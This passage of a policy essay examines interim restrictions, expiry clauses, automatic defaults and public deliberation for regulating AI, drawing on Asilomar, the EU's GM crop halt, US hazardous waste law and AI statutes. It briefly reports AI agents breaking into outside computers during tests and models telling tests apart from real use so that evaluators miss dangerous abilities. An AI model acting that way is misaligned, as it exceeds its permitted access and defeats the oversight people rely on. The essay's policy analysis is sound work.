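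Researchers appear to have observed the pause, although it was voluntary. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to lift most of the pause and rely on safety precautions instead. Laboratories would match their containment to the estimated danger of each experiment, and for riskier work they would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It began relaxing them at the end of 1978, as the feared hazards did not appear, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

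The pause had lasted seven months. It ended so soon partly because Berg's letter allowed the experiments to resume once scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to contain them. Containment was the easier condition to meet, because the scientists could agree on it while still disagreeing about how dangerous the experiments were. The scientists who decided when to end the pause were also the ones whose work it had stopped, and they wanted to get back to work.

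The organisers of Asilomar saved time by limiting the agenda to laboratory safety and setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. At the time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme that would apply genetic engineering to weapons. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha criticise the conference as a model for later technologies because scientists defined the problem as one that scientists could solve. By the standard of a discourse-based strategy, Asilomar fell short because it dealt with the uncertainty but left the ambiguity to others.

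When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month pause on them in July 1976, later extended it, and appointed a board of local residents to review the research. The board heard from both sides through the autumn and in January 1977 recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. The council wrote this advice into law the following month. Cambridge thus completed a public deliberation in about seven months while an interim restriction was in place. The question was narrow and local, and a ban would have applied only in Cambridge. But the residents, unlike the scientists at Asilomar, had no personal stake in restarting the work, and they still ended the pause promptly.

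### The European halt on GM crops

Genetic engineering later produced a much longer pause. After October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops for several years. In June 1999 five member states said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities* (2009), describe the halt as a political decision to wait for a stricter regulatory system. The Commission published its criteria for precaution in February 2000, while the halt was in force.

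The EU adopted a stricter approval law in 2001, which applied from October 2002. Approvals did not resume. The rules on labelling and tracing applied from April 2004, and a month later the Commission approved a sweet maize called Bt-11. If the purpose of the halt was a stricter safety assessment, it outlasted that purpose by 19 months. Its defenders could reply that they had asked for labelling from the start. Neither side could point to an official text to settle the matter, since the EU had never formally adopted the halt. It even denied to the WTO that there was one, as USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* notes. (USTR is the US trade representative's office, which brought the complaint along with Canada and Argentina.)

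In its September 2006 report, the WTO panel found that a general halt on approvals had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel began its work. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the panel treated the halt as a decision to delay approvals rather than as a health measure. The EU had therefore broken its duty to decide without undue delay, and USTR counts 24 such delays among 27 pending applications. Six member states had also banned crops that the EU had approved. They could not rely on Article 5.7 because the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment, and none of the bans was based on an adequate assessment.

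This review also came too late. The United States opened the dispute in May 2003, but the panel reported more than two years after the halt had ended. The panel therefore made no recommendation about it, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. That estimate comes from an interested party, but the ruling did not compensate any exporter who did lose sales.

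The end of the halt did not settle the dispute either. Lieberman and Zito report in *Contested frames* that GM foods were still not readily available in the EU four years after the ruling. Howse and Horn suggest that more science would not have helped, because people's worries about health were mixed with ethical and religious misgivings about food, and with distrust of companies that held much of the relevant knowledge and had an interest in playing down the risks. In the panel's view, though, a measure that fails as a health rule may still be lawful if it also serves other purposes and complies with the WTO's other agreements, which do not require a scientific basis.

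The two pauses differed most in who could end them. The biologists could end their own pause and wanted to. In Europe, an approval needed broad support among governments, so a few that opposed GM crops could prolong the halt and lose little themselves, while exporters and seed companies bore the losses. The European halt also had no official terms, no list of missing evidence and nobody with a duty to review it.

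### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) and then in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He considers a strong version of the principle, on which a government must regulate whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But regulation can cause such harm too. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones while the tests go on. The principle therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein calls this paralysis, which is a different problem from a process that never reaches a decision.

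Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of the precautionary principle. People think it gives them guidance because they notice some risks and overlook others. Vivid dangers come easily to mind, and losing something they have feels worse than failing to gain something new. If an AI model broke into a computer system, it would be on the news, but nobody would report that hospitals were hacked because defenders had to wait for a model that could have found the flaws first.

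The objection defeats the strong version, but the forms of precaution that governments use are mostly weaker. The Commission requires officials to compare the consequences of acting with those of not acting, which is roughly what Sunstein wants. Article 5.7 applies only where there is some evidence of a particular risk. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency test, which rules out a precaution if the same principle, applied with the same standard of evidence, would count against the precaution itself. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm, as long as governments also consider what those precautions may cause.

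The rest of the objection is harder to answer, because someone has to decide which harms to count and how much evidence is enough to act on. Under normative ambiguity, people disagree about both. An official who restricts a model after weighing the risks on both sides avoids Sunstein's contradiction, but has still decided how much each risk matters before the public has discussed it.

### Choosing a rule for the meantime

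In a dispute about values, any interim rule favours one side, whether it restricts or permits. The rule may also influence the final decision, since people who have spent two years with an AI companion will defend it, while few will miss one they never had. The side that the rule favours can also wait, while its opponents have to win agreement to change it.

The United States came close to adopting an interim permission in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said this would give Congress time to write a national standard. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Pausing enforcement of state laws would have been as much a temporary measure as a ban on new models, and no more neutral.

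Since no interim rule is neutral, the best an authority can do is justify its rule with a reason that both sides can accept without changing their minds about the risk. Reversibility is a promising reason, because both sides want the eventual decision to count. An authority could therefore forbid only those steps that the participants could not later undo. This rule sometimes favours the developer. For example, it would let a company sell access to a model that it can switch off, and would prevent it only from publishing the weights.

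Reversibility works less well as a criterion when both choices do permanent harm. If a model would help doctors diagnose a fatal disease, patients who die while an assembly meets lose as much as anyone the model might injure. Reversibility also doesn't account for the size of a loss, and a small permanent loss may matter less than a large temporary one. Finally, a restriction that an official could lift quickly may be politically impossible to lift, as exporters of GM crops discovered.

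Making a measure reversible does not satisfy people who object to the measure itself, however briefly it lasts. Someone who believes that a machine should never choose whom to kill will not accept a trial period for autonomous weapons. Similarly, people who regard publishing model weights as free speech will see a temporary ban as censorship, and American courts are especially suspicious of censorship before publication.

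Courts sometimes divide the cost of an interim rule between the parties. In the US federal courts, a private party that wins an injunction before trial normally has to provide security to compensate its opponent if the court later finds that the injunction was wrong. The federal government is exempt, but a legislature could nevertheless apply the idea to AI by compensating a developer if the public eventually approved a model that the authority had held back. In the earlier example of the hospital and the software company, this would address the company's question about why it should bear the loss. It would also give the treasury a reason to want the deliberation finished. But the developer's losses would be hard to estimate, and taxpayers might resent paying a rich company for waiting.

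### What to restrict

People who argue about "pausing AI" often mean very different measures. The Commission's proportionality requirement favours the narrowest measure that still prevents the harm.

| What the authority restricts | Example | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One capability | Refusing to write attack code except for vetted defenders | Attacks by users who get around the refusals |
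| One use | No chatbots in children's toys | Harm from the same model elsewhere |
| Release | No publication of weights, or no public access | Harm during testing and inside the company |
| Development | No training of more capable models | Harm from models that already exist |

The first three leave the developer free to continue its research, so they are less burdensome, and a legislature can lift them without rebuilding an industry. They also more closely match what people are disputing. A parent who doubts that toys should talk back need not object to a model that checks software for flaws. A halt to development is a much larger step, and its value depends on what rival developers do.

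But narrow restrictions can miss the danger. A ban on release would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing. An interim rule for such models would have to cover the tests, for example by requiring evaluators to keep the models off the open internet. To limit one capability, the developer must also know where it begins, and much of the skill used to find and fix flaws can also be used to exploit them.

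### Interim restrictions on AI so far

Governments have already suspended several AI services. The table includes one case from 2023 because it set the pattern.

| Government | What it restricted | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | ChatGPT's use of Italians' personal data | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 |
| Italy | The same for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | No end date in the order |
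| South Korea | New downloads of DeepSeek's app | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 |
| Indonesia | Access to xAI's chatbot Grok | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026, on conditions |
| Malaysia | Access to Grok | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 |

In the first case, Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI a list of demands, including clearer information for users and a plan to check their ages. Within weeks, OpenAI had met enough of them to restore the service. South Korea's regulator acted because of how DeepSeek handled personal data, and let existing users keep the app while the company made changes. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children, and lifted the blocks after xAI promised safeguards.

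Four of the five restrictions ended within about ten weeks, so paralysis is not inevitable. But these cases were comparatively easy. None of the authorities was waiting for the public to reach a view. They could say what the company had to change, the company could change it, and few people defended the conduct in question.

A proposal from California is closer to provisional precaution in a dispute about values. In January 2026, state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill to ban the sale of toys with AI chatbots for four years, so that regulators would have time to write safety rules. People disagree about whether a child should have an artificial friend, and four years would be long enough to hold several citizens' assemblies on the question. But the delay was meant for writing safety rules, and regulators could use all of it for that while parents remained as divided as before. European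 law also contains a broader power, which since August 2026 has allowed the Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Requiring approval before release would make restriction the default for every model covered. China comes closest. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules are called "interim measures" but contain no expiry date. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 to bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The White House's framework of August 2026 is voluntary. Even if it were compulsory, its 30-day limit would expire before an average citizens' jury had finished.

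### Whether it prevents paralysis and irrelevance

Provisional precaution works well against irrelevance if an authority can identify the irreversible step and stop it. The planned release of a dangerous model's weights is the clearest case. The authority can order the developer to keep the weights private for a few months, and a citizen panel that meets in that time will still have something to decide. Meanwhile, the developer can earn money from the model on its own servers, although independent researchers who need the weights would lose out. The restriction achieves much less if another developer has already published a model of similar ability, or if the harm comes from tests that the order doesn't cover. The authority also needs the legal powers in advance. Authorities in Italy and Malaysia could act within days because they already had them, whereas a legislature that had to create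 them after a developer announced a release would probably be too late.

Provisional precaution has a mixed record on paralysis, and much depends on how the restriction is supposed to end. A restriction imposed for lack of evidence can end when the evidence arrives, provided somebody has a duty to look for it. If the dispute is about values, the same restriction may never end, since its supporters can always ask for another study. Cambridge avoided this by giving the question to residents who were not harmed by the pause and did not gain from prolonging it. An authority restricting an AI model could do the same, and could state in the order what will happen to the model if the residents fail to agree.

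## Review cycles, expiry dates and automatic defaults

An authority that restricts an AI model can state in the same order when the restriction ends. A legislature that passes a lasting law can likewise set in advance when and how it will be revised. People who still disagree about a risk may accept such a rule, because they know when they will next have a chance to change it. Researchers call this planned adaptation when the government also commits to gathering new evidence for the revision. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that considered the idea for driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

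### Five ways to build in a correction

Suppose a legislature bans companies from publishing the weights of any model that passes a certain hacking test. It could provide for later correction of the ban in five ways.

| Device | What starts it | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | A date, such as every January | A reviewer recommends, then the legislature or an agency decides | The ban continues |
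| Event-triggered review | An event, such as a serious break-in | The same bodies, once somebody confirms the event | The ban continues |
| Expiry clause | A date | The legislature, which may renew the ban | The ban ends |
| Delegated power to amend details | The agency's own judgment, or a duty to keep the test current | The agency, within limits set by the legislature | The old test stays in force |
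| Automatic default | An agency's failure to set a new test by a deadline | The legislature, when it writes the law | The fallback rule in the law takes effect |

In a dispute about values, the last column matters most because the side that benefits from inaction can wait. Supporters of the ban can ignore a reviewer's report, but if the ban has an expiry clause, they need a majority to keep it.

Event-triggered reviews can respond faster than scheduled ones, but only to events that people notice. A new AI capability is easier to miss than a plane crash. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may fail to notice a dangerous ability before deployment. If the legislature had tied the review to a test score, the missed ability would not trigger it.

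### Whether promised reviews take place

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes in which the government had committed both to re-examining a rule and to gathering new evidence for the review. They found 32 candidates, mostly in environment, health and safety, and discarded more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried out the plan or because it did not involve substantive changes to rules. Six of the discarded programmes were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that an agency had kept any of them.

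In other programmes, some agencies changed rules without studying what the rules had achieved. The road safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust a rule.

Only five programmes qualified, covering air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The search was informal and may have missed others. But the five include some of the country's most important safety programmes, so planned adaptation is evidently possible where a lot is at stake.

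The air quality programme is the most developed. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years from 1980. The agency often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it completed reviews for all six, tightening some limits and relaxing others. It changed the limit on airborne particles three times, and it also changed what it measured. It first measured all suspended particles, because people worried about visible smoke. When studies linked the harm to smaller particles, it switched to those under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Congress had paid for ten years of research to support these reviews. Reviewers of AI laws that use computing power in training as a sign of danger may likewise need to replace the measure, not just raise the threshold.

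Aircraft safety reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, which other bodies may accept or refuse. According to McCray and colleagues, the authorities had carried out more than 80 percent of the board's more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on DC-10s and critics charged that officials had resisted the board's advice about the problem.

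All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. This protects the science from political pressure but leaves no place for public discussion of how much risk is acceptable. In the air quality reviews, the head of the EPA makes that judgment.

Later work supports the finding that governments promise more reviews than they complete. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the purpose of a review and the institution that conducts it. A review may ask whether a rule is still relevant, how to improve it, or what it teaches about writing other rules, and one office may not do all three well. EU legislators use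 review clauses widely, but it is not always clear what those reviews should produce, according to the audit summarised in *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation*.

### What happens when rules expire

An expiry clause takes effect even if no one reviews the law. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic assault weapons for ten years. In March 2004, the Senate voted to add a renewal of the ban to another bill, but that bill failed, and the House never voted on renewal. The ban ended that September. Ten years of evidence had not settled a dispute that was largely about values, and because the ban expired by default, its supporters needed a new majority to keep it and did not get one.

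Expiry clauses can also lead to renewal. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It extended the other two several times, but they lapsed in 2020 when it failed to agree on a further extension. An expiry clause therefore forces legislators to either take responsibility for a rule or lose it, but they can do either without much deliberation.

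A legislature also has to choose the date. In the earlier illustration of a 12-month deliberation, the expected loss was 6.4 for permitting a use of AI, 4.2 for a restriction that was certain to end and 7.0 for one that might become permanent. Suppose the restriction instead expires after six months, halfway through the deliberation, and developers may then proceed. The expected loss is

0.7 × (0.5 × 6) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.02 × 6)) × 100 = 2.1 + 3.4 = 5.5

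With these invented numbers, a restriction that expires too early is still better than either no restriction or one that might never end. The best choice is an expiry date shortly after the deliberation is due to finish. If the deliberation runs late, the legislature could allow one short extension, but each further extension would again risk making the restriction permanent.

### The hazardous waste deadlines

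The best-known automatic defaults come from American waste law. In the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976, Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. The agency missed the deadline and issued the main rules between 1980 and 1982 under a court order (Hill, 1991, *An Overview of RCRA*). The Reagan administration then delayed further rules, and the agency faced a scandal over alleged mismanagement and political favouritism. In the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Congress wrote the consequences of any further delay into the law.

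The law mainly targeted land disposal, which includes landfills, waste ponds and injection wells. Congress gave the EPA a series of deadlines, counted from November 1984, for deciding which wastes companies could still dispose of this way.

| Deadline | Wastes | What would happen if the EPA did not act |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Solvents and dioxins | A ban on land disposal |
| 32 months | Certain liquids and other wastes containing, for example, cyanides, toxic metals or PCBs | A ban on land disposal |
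| 45 months | First third of the other listed wastes | Landfills and ponds only if they met new technical standards and the waste producer certified that it had no practical alternative |
| 55 months | Second third | The same |
| 66 months | All the rest | A ban on land disposal |

(Separate deadlines applied to deep injection wells.) The EPA could postpone a ban by up to two years if companies had nowhere to treat the waste.

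GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a report by the congressional audit office, counted 76 deadlines in the amendments to that act, eight of them with automatic defaults. By April 1988, four tasks with defaults and 62 without had fallen due. The EPA had completed three of the four and 24 of the 62 (39 percent). The fourth task with a default was to decide 150 petitions from companies that wanted exemptions. The EPA had decided all but three, and the temporary exemptions for those three then ended automatically.

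Four cases are too few to prove much, but a later comparison supports the same conclusion. EPA (1990) announced the last of the five main disposal rules on 8 May 1990, the final deadline. For wastes that the agency listed as hazardous after 1984, Congress gave it six months per waste but attached no automatic ban. EPA acknowledges in *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* that it missed those deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the agency issued the remaining rules in four phases between 1991 and 1998. Without the threat of a ban, EPA was years late in making the same kind of decision, under the same law, that it had made on time when delay would have triggered one.

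The official who ran the EPA's waste office until February 1988 told GAO that deadlines had drawn attention away from tasks without deadlines. The agency estimated that about 2,500 waste sites might be leaking, but it had set no goals for cleaning them up, and GAO warned that the work could last until 2025. The EPA also had to reconsider some of the treatment standards in the rule it issued on the day of the final deadline, after a waste company challenged part of the rule in court.

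### Choosing the default

The 1984 bans probably worked because they threatened those who had gained from delay. If the EPA issued no rules, chemical companies would lose their cheapest means of disposal, so they had a reason to want the rules on time. Porter (1986), then head of the EPA's waste programmes, described the automatic requirements as typically "more draconian" than the agency's own.

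A default encourages delay if the people who can cause delay prefer it to any likely rule. Suppose Congress gave an agency a deadline to set standards for publishing model weights, and banned publication if the agency missed it. An agency head who opposed all open-weight models could get the ban by doing nothing. If the default were unrestricted publication, an agency head who opposed regulation could also get the outcome they wanted by doing nothing. A legislature should therefore choose the default that the people who can cause delay would like least. It may not know who they will be, because the agency's leadership can change after the next election.

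Defaults can also be milder. When Congress required new food labels in 1990, it provided that the regulator's proposed rules would become final if the regulator missed the deadline for finishing them, so companies and consumers knew the fallback beforehand and could comment on it. The default in American merger law favours companies, which notify the government of a large merger and may usually complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

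Writing a default also requires legislators to settle technical details themselves. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* observes that much of the law reads like a set of agency regulations, and Hill describes the law as a turning point after which Congress stopped relying on the EPA's expert judgment. Congress even specified the concentrations at which the ban would cover certain liquid wastes, such as 500 milligrams of arsenic per litre. Arsenic's toxicity has not changed since 1984, but a limit on computing power can lose its meaning within a year or two. A default for AI would last longer if it referred to current conditions. For example, it could ban publishing the weights of any model that scores higher on official hacking tests than any model already public.

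### How AI laws provide for revision

The EU AI Act uses most of these devices. Every year, the European Commission must check whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas. A general review of the law follows every four years from August 2029. The Act also contains a kind of event trigger. If a panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission to a dangerous general-purpose model, the Commission can impose the stricter duties for systemic risk even if the model falls below the computing threshold.

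The Commission can change some parts of the law more easily than others. It can amend the threshold and add high-risk uses within the areas that the Act already covers. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission has to propose a new law to ban a practice or add a new area. This division is sensible on the whole, because it leaves the most value-laden judgments to elected bodies. The Commission's delegated powers expire in August 2029, but they renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the member states object. This expiry date is therefore much weaker than the one in the assault weapons ban.

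The Commission's original plan for postponing the high-risk rules included a backstop date. The rules for uses such as recruitment would have started once the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. Without that date, slow work by the standards bodies could have postponed the rules indefinitely. Parliament and the member states kept the date but dropped the provision tying the start to the Commission's confirmation.

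California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. A frontier model is currently defined as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The department can only advise, so the current definitions remain unless the legislature changes them. If the legislature acts on a January 2027 recommendation in its ordinary session, the new definition will normally apply from January 2028. The yearly review is also limited to whom the law covers, and does not assess whether publishing a framework is enough to keep people safe.

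Congress has not yet passed such a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so its effect would depend heavily on what happens if the regulator doesn't answer. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would take 18 months to start.

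*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly with a much shorter timetable. Technical, health and security agencies would define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each, and publish these standards within six months. Kornbluh separately argues that any law on AI should include default rules for missed deadlines, and cites the hazardous waste law as the model. That law's history supports her argument, because Congress also gave the EPA six months for newly listed wastes but set no default, and the EPA took years.

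The next table compares these timetables with the growth in METR's time horizon, calculated as before. It includes the proposal in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) that government bodies using AI should review their controls every three or six months. Nobody has tested this scheme in practice.

| Provision | Interval or delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
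|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier's quarterly review | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Kelly's deadline for standards | 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| California's recommendations and the EU's yearly check | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Start of most SAFE AI Act measures | 18 months | 32 times | 6 times |
| The EU's general review | 48 months | Too large to be meaningful | 116 times |

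A four-year cycle is reasonable for questions whose answers last, such as whether the EU needs a separate AI agency, but much too slow for a list of dangerous capabilities. The yearly reviews are slower in practice than they appear in the table, because California needs about another year to turn advice into law. Kelly's interval suits the pace of AI best, but it is a deadline for the first standards, which will also go out of date. With a start date 18 months away, writing technical details into the law now is risky because they could be obsolete before they apply.

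### Failures of repeated revision

The most common failure is that nobody does the review, sometimes for good reasons. McCray and colleagues heard from agency staff that their budgets barely covered new rules, and suggest that agencies also fear looking weak if they change their minds. The prospect of a review may lead companies to put off complying with a rule that might soon disappear. In all the clearest cases of review, somebody outside the agency, usually Congress, had required it. Lawsuits helped too, so a review is more likely to happen if the law lets citizens sue over a missed one. Reviews also depend on funding. Scientists used to review the official nutrition standards about every five years, but after regular funding ended in the 1990s, they did so only when several sponsors could pay.

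Rules can also become hard to change before their first review, because the firms they protect from competition come to defend them. McCray and colleagues speculate that regulated firms value stability even more than good rules. An early first review therefore achieves more than a later one of equal quality. A legislature could schedule it for six months after a rule takes effect, then lengthen the interval as evidence builds that the rule works.

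But each revision also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. A company with a permanent office in Brussels or Washington can attend every consultation, while a patients' group may manage only one. McCray and colleagues think this may be why public-interest groups have not campaigned for regular reviews, though they offer no evidence beyond the groups' silence. One remedy is to restrict what each review can reopen, so that a company can dispute the latest hacking test every six months but must wait four years to dispute whether there should be a limit at all. Another is to give part of the reviewing to randomly selected citizens and pay them for their time. Lobbyists will still supply them with arguments, but cannot wear them down over several rounds if each round has new members.

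Fast corrections can pile up into a system that nobody designed. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare such corrections to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool of trade and security policy, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. This approach avoided paralysis but produced no general rule that the public could examine or the next developer could follow. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to replace such patches with a new expert agency. Until then, expiry dates would help, because having to renew a patch would give officials an occasion to consider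 replacing it with a law.

Finally, experts can end up making value judgments that are presented as technical updates. Suppose an agency raises the score at which a model counts as dangerous because new models all exceed the old one. It might be correcting a bad test, or it might be accepting more danger because the industry would find the old limit inconvenient, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. The division of labour suggested earlier for computing thresholds would help, provided that citizens set the level of protection in ordinary terms. They might decide, for example, that a published model should not enable an amateur to break into a hospital's network. The agency would publish its reasons for each new test, and if it could no longer maintain that level of protection at a reasonable cost, it would have to return the question to a citizen panel.

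### Matching the device to the failure

Expiry clauses offer the strongest protection against an interim restriction that never ends, but they increase the risk that public deliberation becomes irrelevant because the restriction lapses before the public has reached a conclusion. Automatic defaults address the other kind of paralysis, in which an authority never decides. A default can itself become permanent, so it needs an expiry date unless the legislature would accept keeping it indefinitely.

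Delegated powers do the most to keep a decision from becoming obsolete, because an agency can change a test or a threshold in months. They do little to prevent paralysis, since the agency can fail to use them. Event-triggered reviews also reduce the risk of obsolescence if the event comes before the worst harm. A calendar review doesn't protect very well against obsolescence or paralysis if missing it has no consequence, but it is much more useful if a default takes effect when the review is missed.

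An authority could combine these devices around a single deliberation. It might ban a company from publishing a model's weights for 12 months, ask a citizen panel to report by the eighth month, and commit to deciding by the tenth. If it missed that deadline, the panel's recommendation would take effect for a year, or, if the panel had not agreed on one, the ban would end on schedule. An authority that disliked the recommendation would therefore have to decide on time to keep it from taking effect. Opponents of publication could not prolong the ban by refusing to compromise, though supporters of publication might hold out until it expired. In the United States, letting a citizen panel make a binding rule, even by default, would probably face a constitutional challenge, so Congress might have to choose the fallback itself.

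Planned adaptation works only for mistakes that people can still correct. Review dates are therefore a better reason to adopt a restriction early than to permit an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights.

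## Deliberating before the decision is needed

An authority can correct a rule at its next review, but it cannot recall published model weights. To influence an irreversible step like this, the public would need to reach a view before any developer was ready to take it. Anticipatory deliberation is public discussion, before a capability or event appears, of what should happen if it does. It can take a year without delaying anything, because nobody is waiting for the answer yet.

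### From scenario to standing instruction

A government could prepare in five steps for more incidents like those of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computers during tests.

| Step | What might happen in this case |
|---|---|
| Build scenarios | Specialists describe several possible break-ins, which differ in how much damage the agent does and how many hospitals rely on the model |
| Ask conditional questions | Organisers ask a citizen panel whether, if an agent breaks into outside systems and its developer cannot explain why, officials may order the developer to switch off every copy |
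| Record the judgments and reasons | The panel answers yes, for up to 14 days, except where patients' care depends on the model; a minority would allow no exceptions |
| Attach the judgments to a trigger | The legislature gives officials this power, which they may use once a public testing body confirms a break-in |
| Check what officials did | After each use of the power, a new panel examines whether officials kept to the limits |

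The panel's reasons matter because the real incident will differ from the scenarios. If officials know that the panel exempted hospitals to protect patients, they can work out that it would probably have exempted an ambulance service too.

It is safer to let several kinds of evidence trigger the power, because a developer often learns of an incident first and may prefer to keep quiet, and tests can miss a dangerous ability.

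The panel's answer does not depend on which model breaks in, so it should outlast several generations of models. It would still need a review date, because it could become outdated if, for example, hospitals came to depend on AI far more than the panel had assumed.

### GM Nation? and the move to earlier engagement

Britain's 2003 national debate on GM crops, GM Nation?, is a standard example of public deliberation that came too late. An advisory commission with members from all sides of the dispute had called for a public debate in 2001, and the government agreed in July 2002. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the design, which the researchers observed as the debate's official evaluators. In November 2002 the organisers held nine small workshops, mostly to learn how ordinary people framed the issue. The main debate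 ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. About 20,000 people attended open meetings, from six national events to some 600 local ones, and the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires. Because anyone could come to the meetings, the organisers also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population, who met twice and researched the subject in the two weeks between.

The organisers reported in September that people were generally uneasy about GM and that few supported growing the crops commercially soon. According to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003), attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the subject. But participants were more hostile to GM food than the general public. The evaluators commissioned a separate opinion survey, which put overall opposition at 36 percent, according to FoodNavigator's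 *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, agreed in principle to the commercial growing of one type of GM maize. FoodNavigator's *UK agrees to GM crop, in principle* (2004) reports that she relied on a scientific review, which had found no case for ruling out all GM crops, and that consumer campaigners accused the government of ignoring the debate. Rowe and colleagues also concluded that the debate had only a minor influence on policy. Three weeks later Bayer, the maize's developer and the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, dropped its plans, so a commercial decision settled the matter that 20,000 people had met to discuss. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reports that the company blamed government constraints for making the crop unprofitable.

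The debate was late because companies had already developed the crops, the EU had already consented to the maize, and campaigners had been attacking trial fields for years. It was also rushed. In a film from The Open University, one of the organisers recalls getting, with difficulty, twice the original budget and a significant extension. The debate still ended three months before the results of the government's farm trials appeared, so people discussed the crops without the most relevant new evidence. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* adds that both camps were entrenched by then, and that discussion so late tends to narrow to whether a product is safe.

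In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) argued that the public should enter the discussion "upstream", while researchers and companies are still choosing what to develop. People could then ask who would own a technology, who would benefit and whether anyone needed it. In July 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, also called for a debate on nanotechnology before positions hardened, and the government's ten-year science strategy promised earlier debate on new technologies generally.

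Wilsdon and Willis also describe a case that suggests timing was only part of the problem. In 1994, before British shops sold any GM food, the Science Museum and a research council held a three-day conference on plant biotechnology. A panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote conclusions, but the organisers had no way to get them into policy. Britain had therefore already deliberated about GM crops nine years before GM Nation?, with no visible effect.

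### Guston's anticipatory governance

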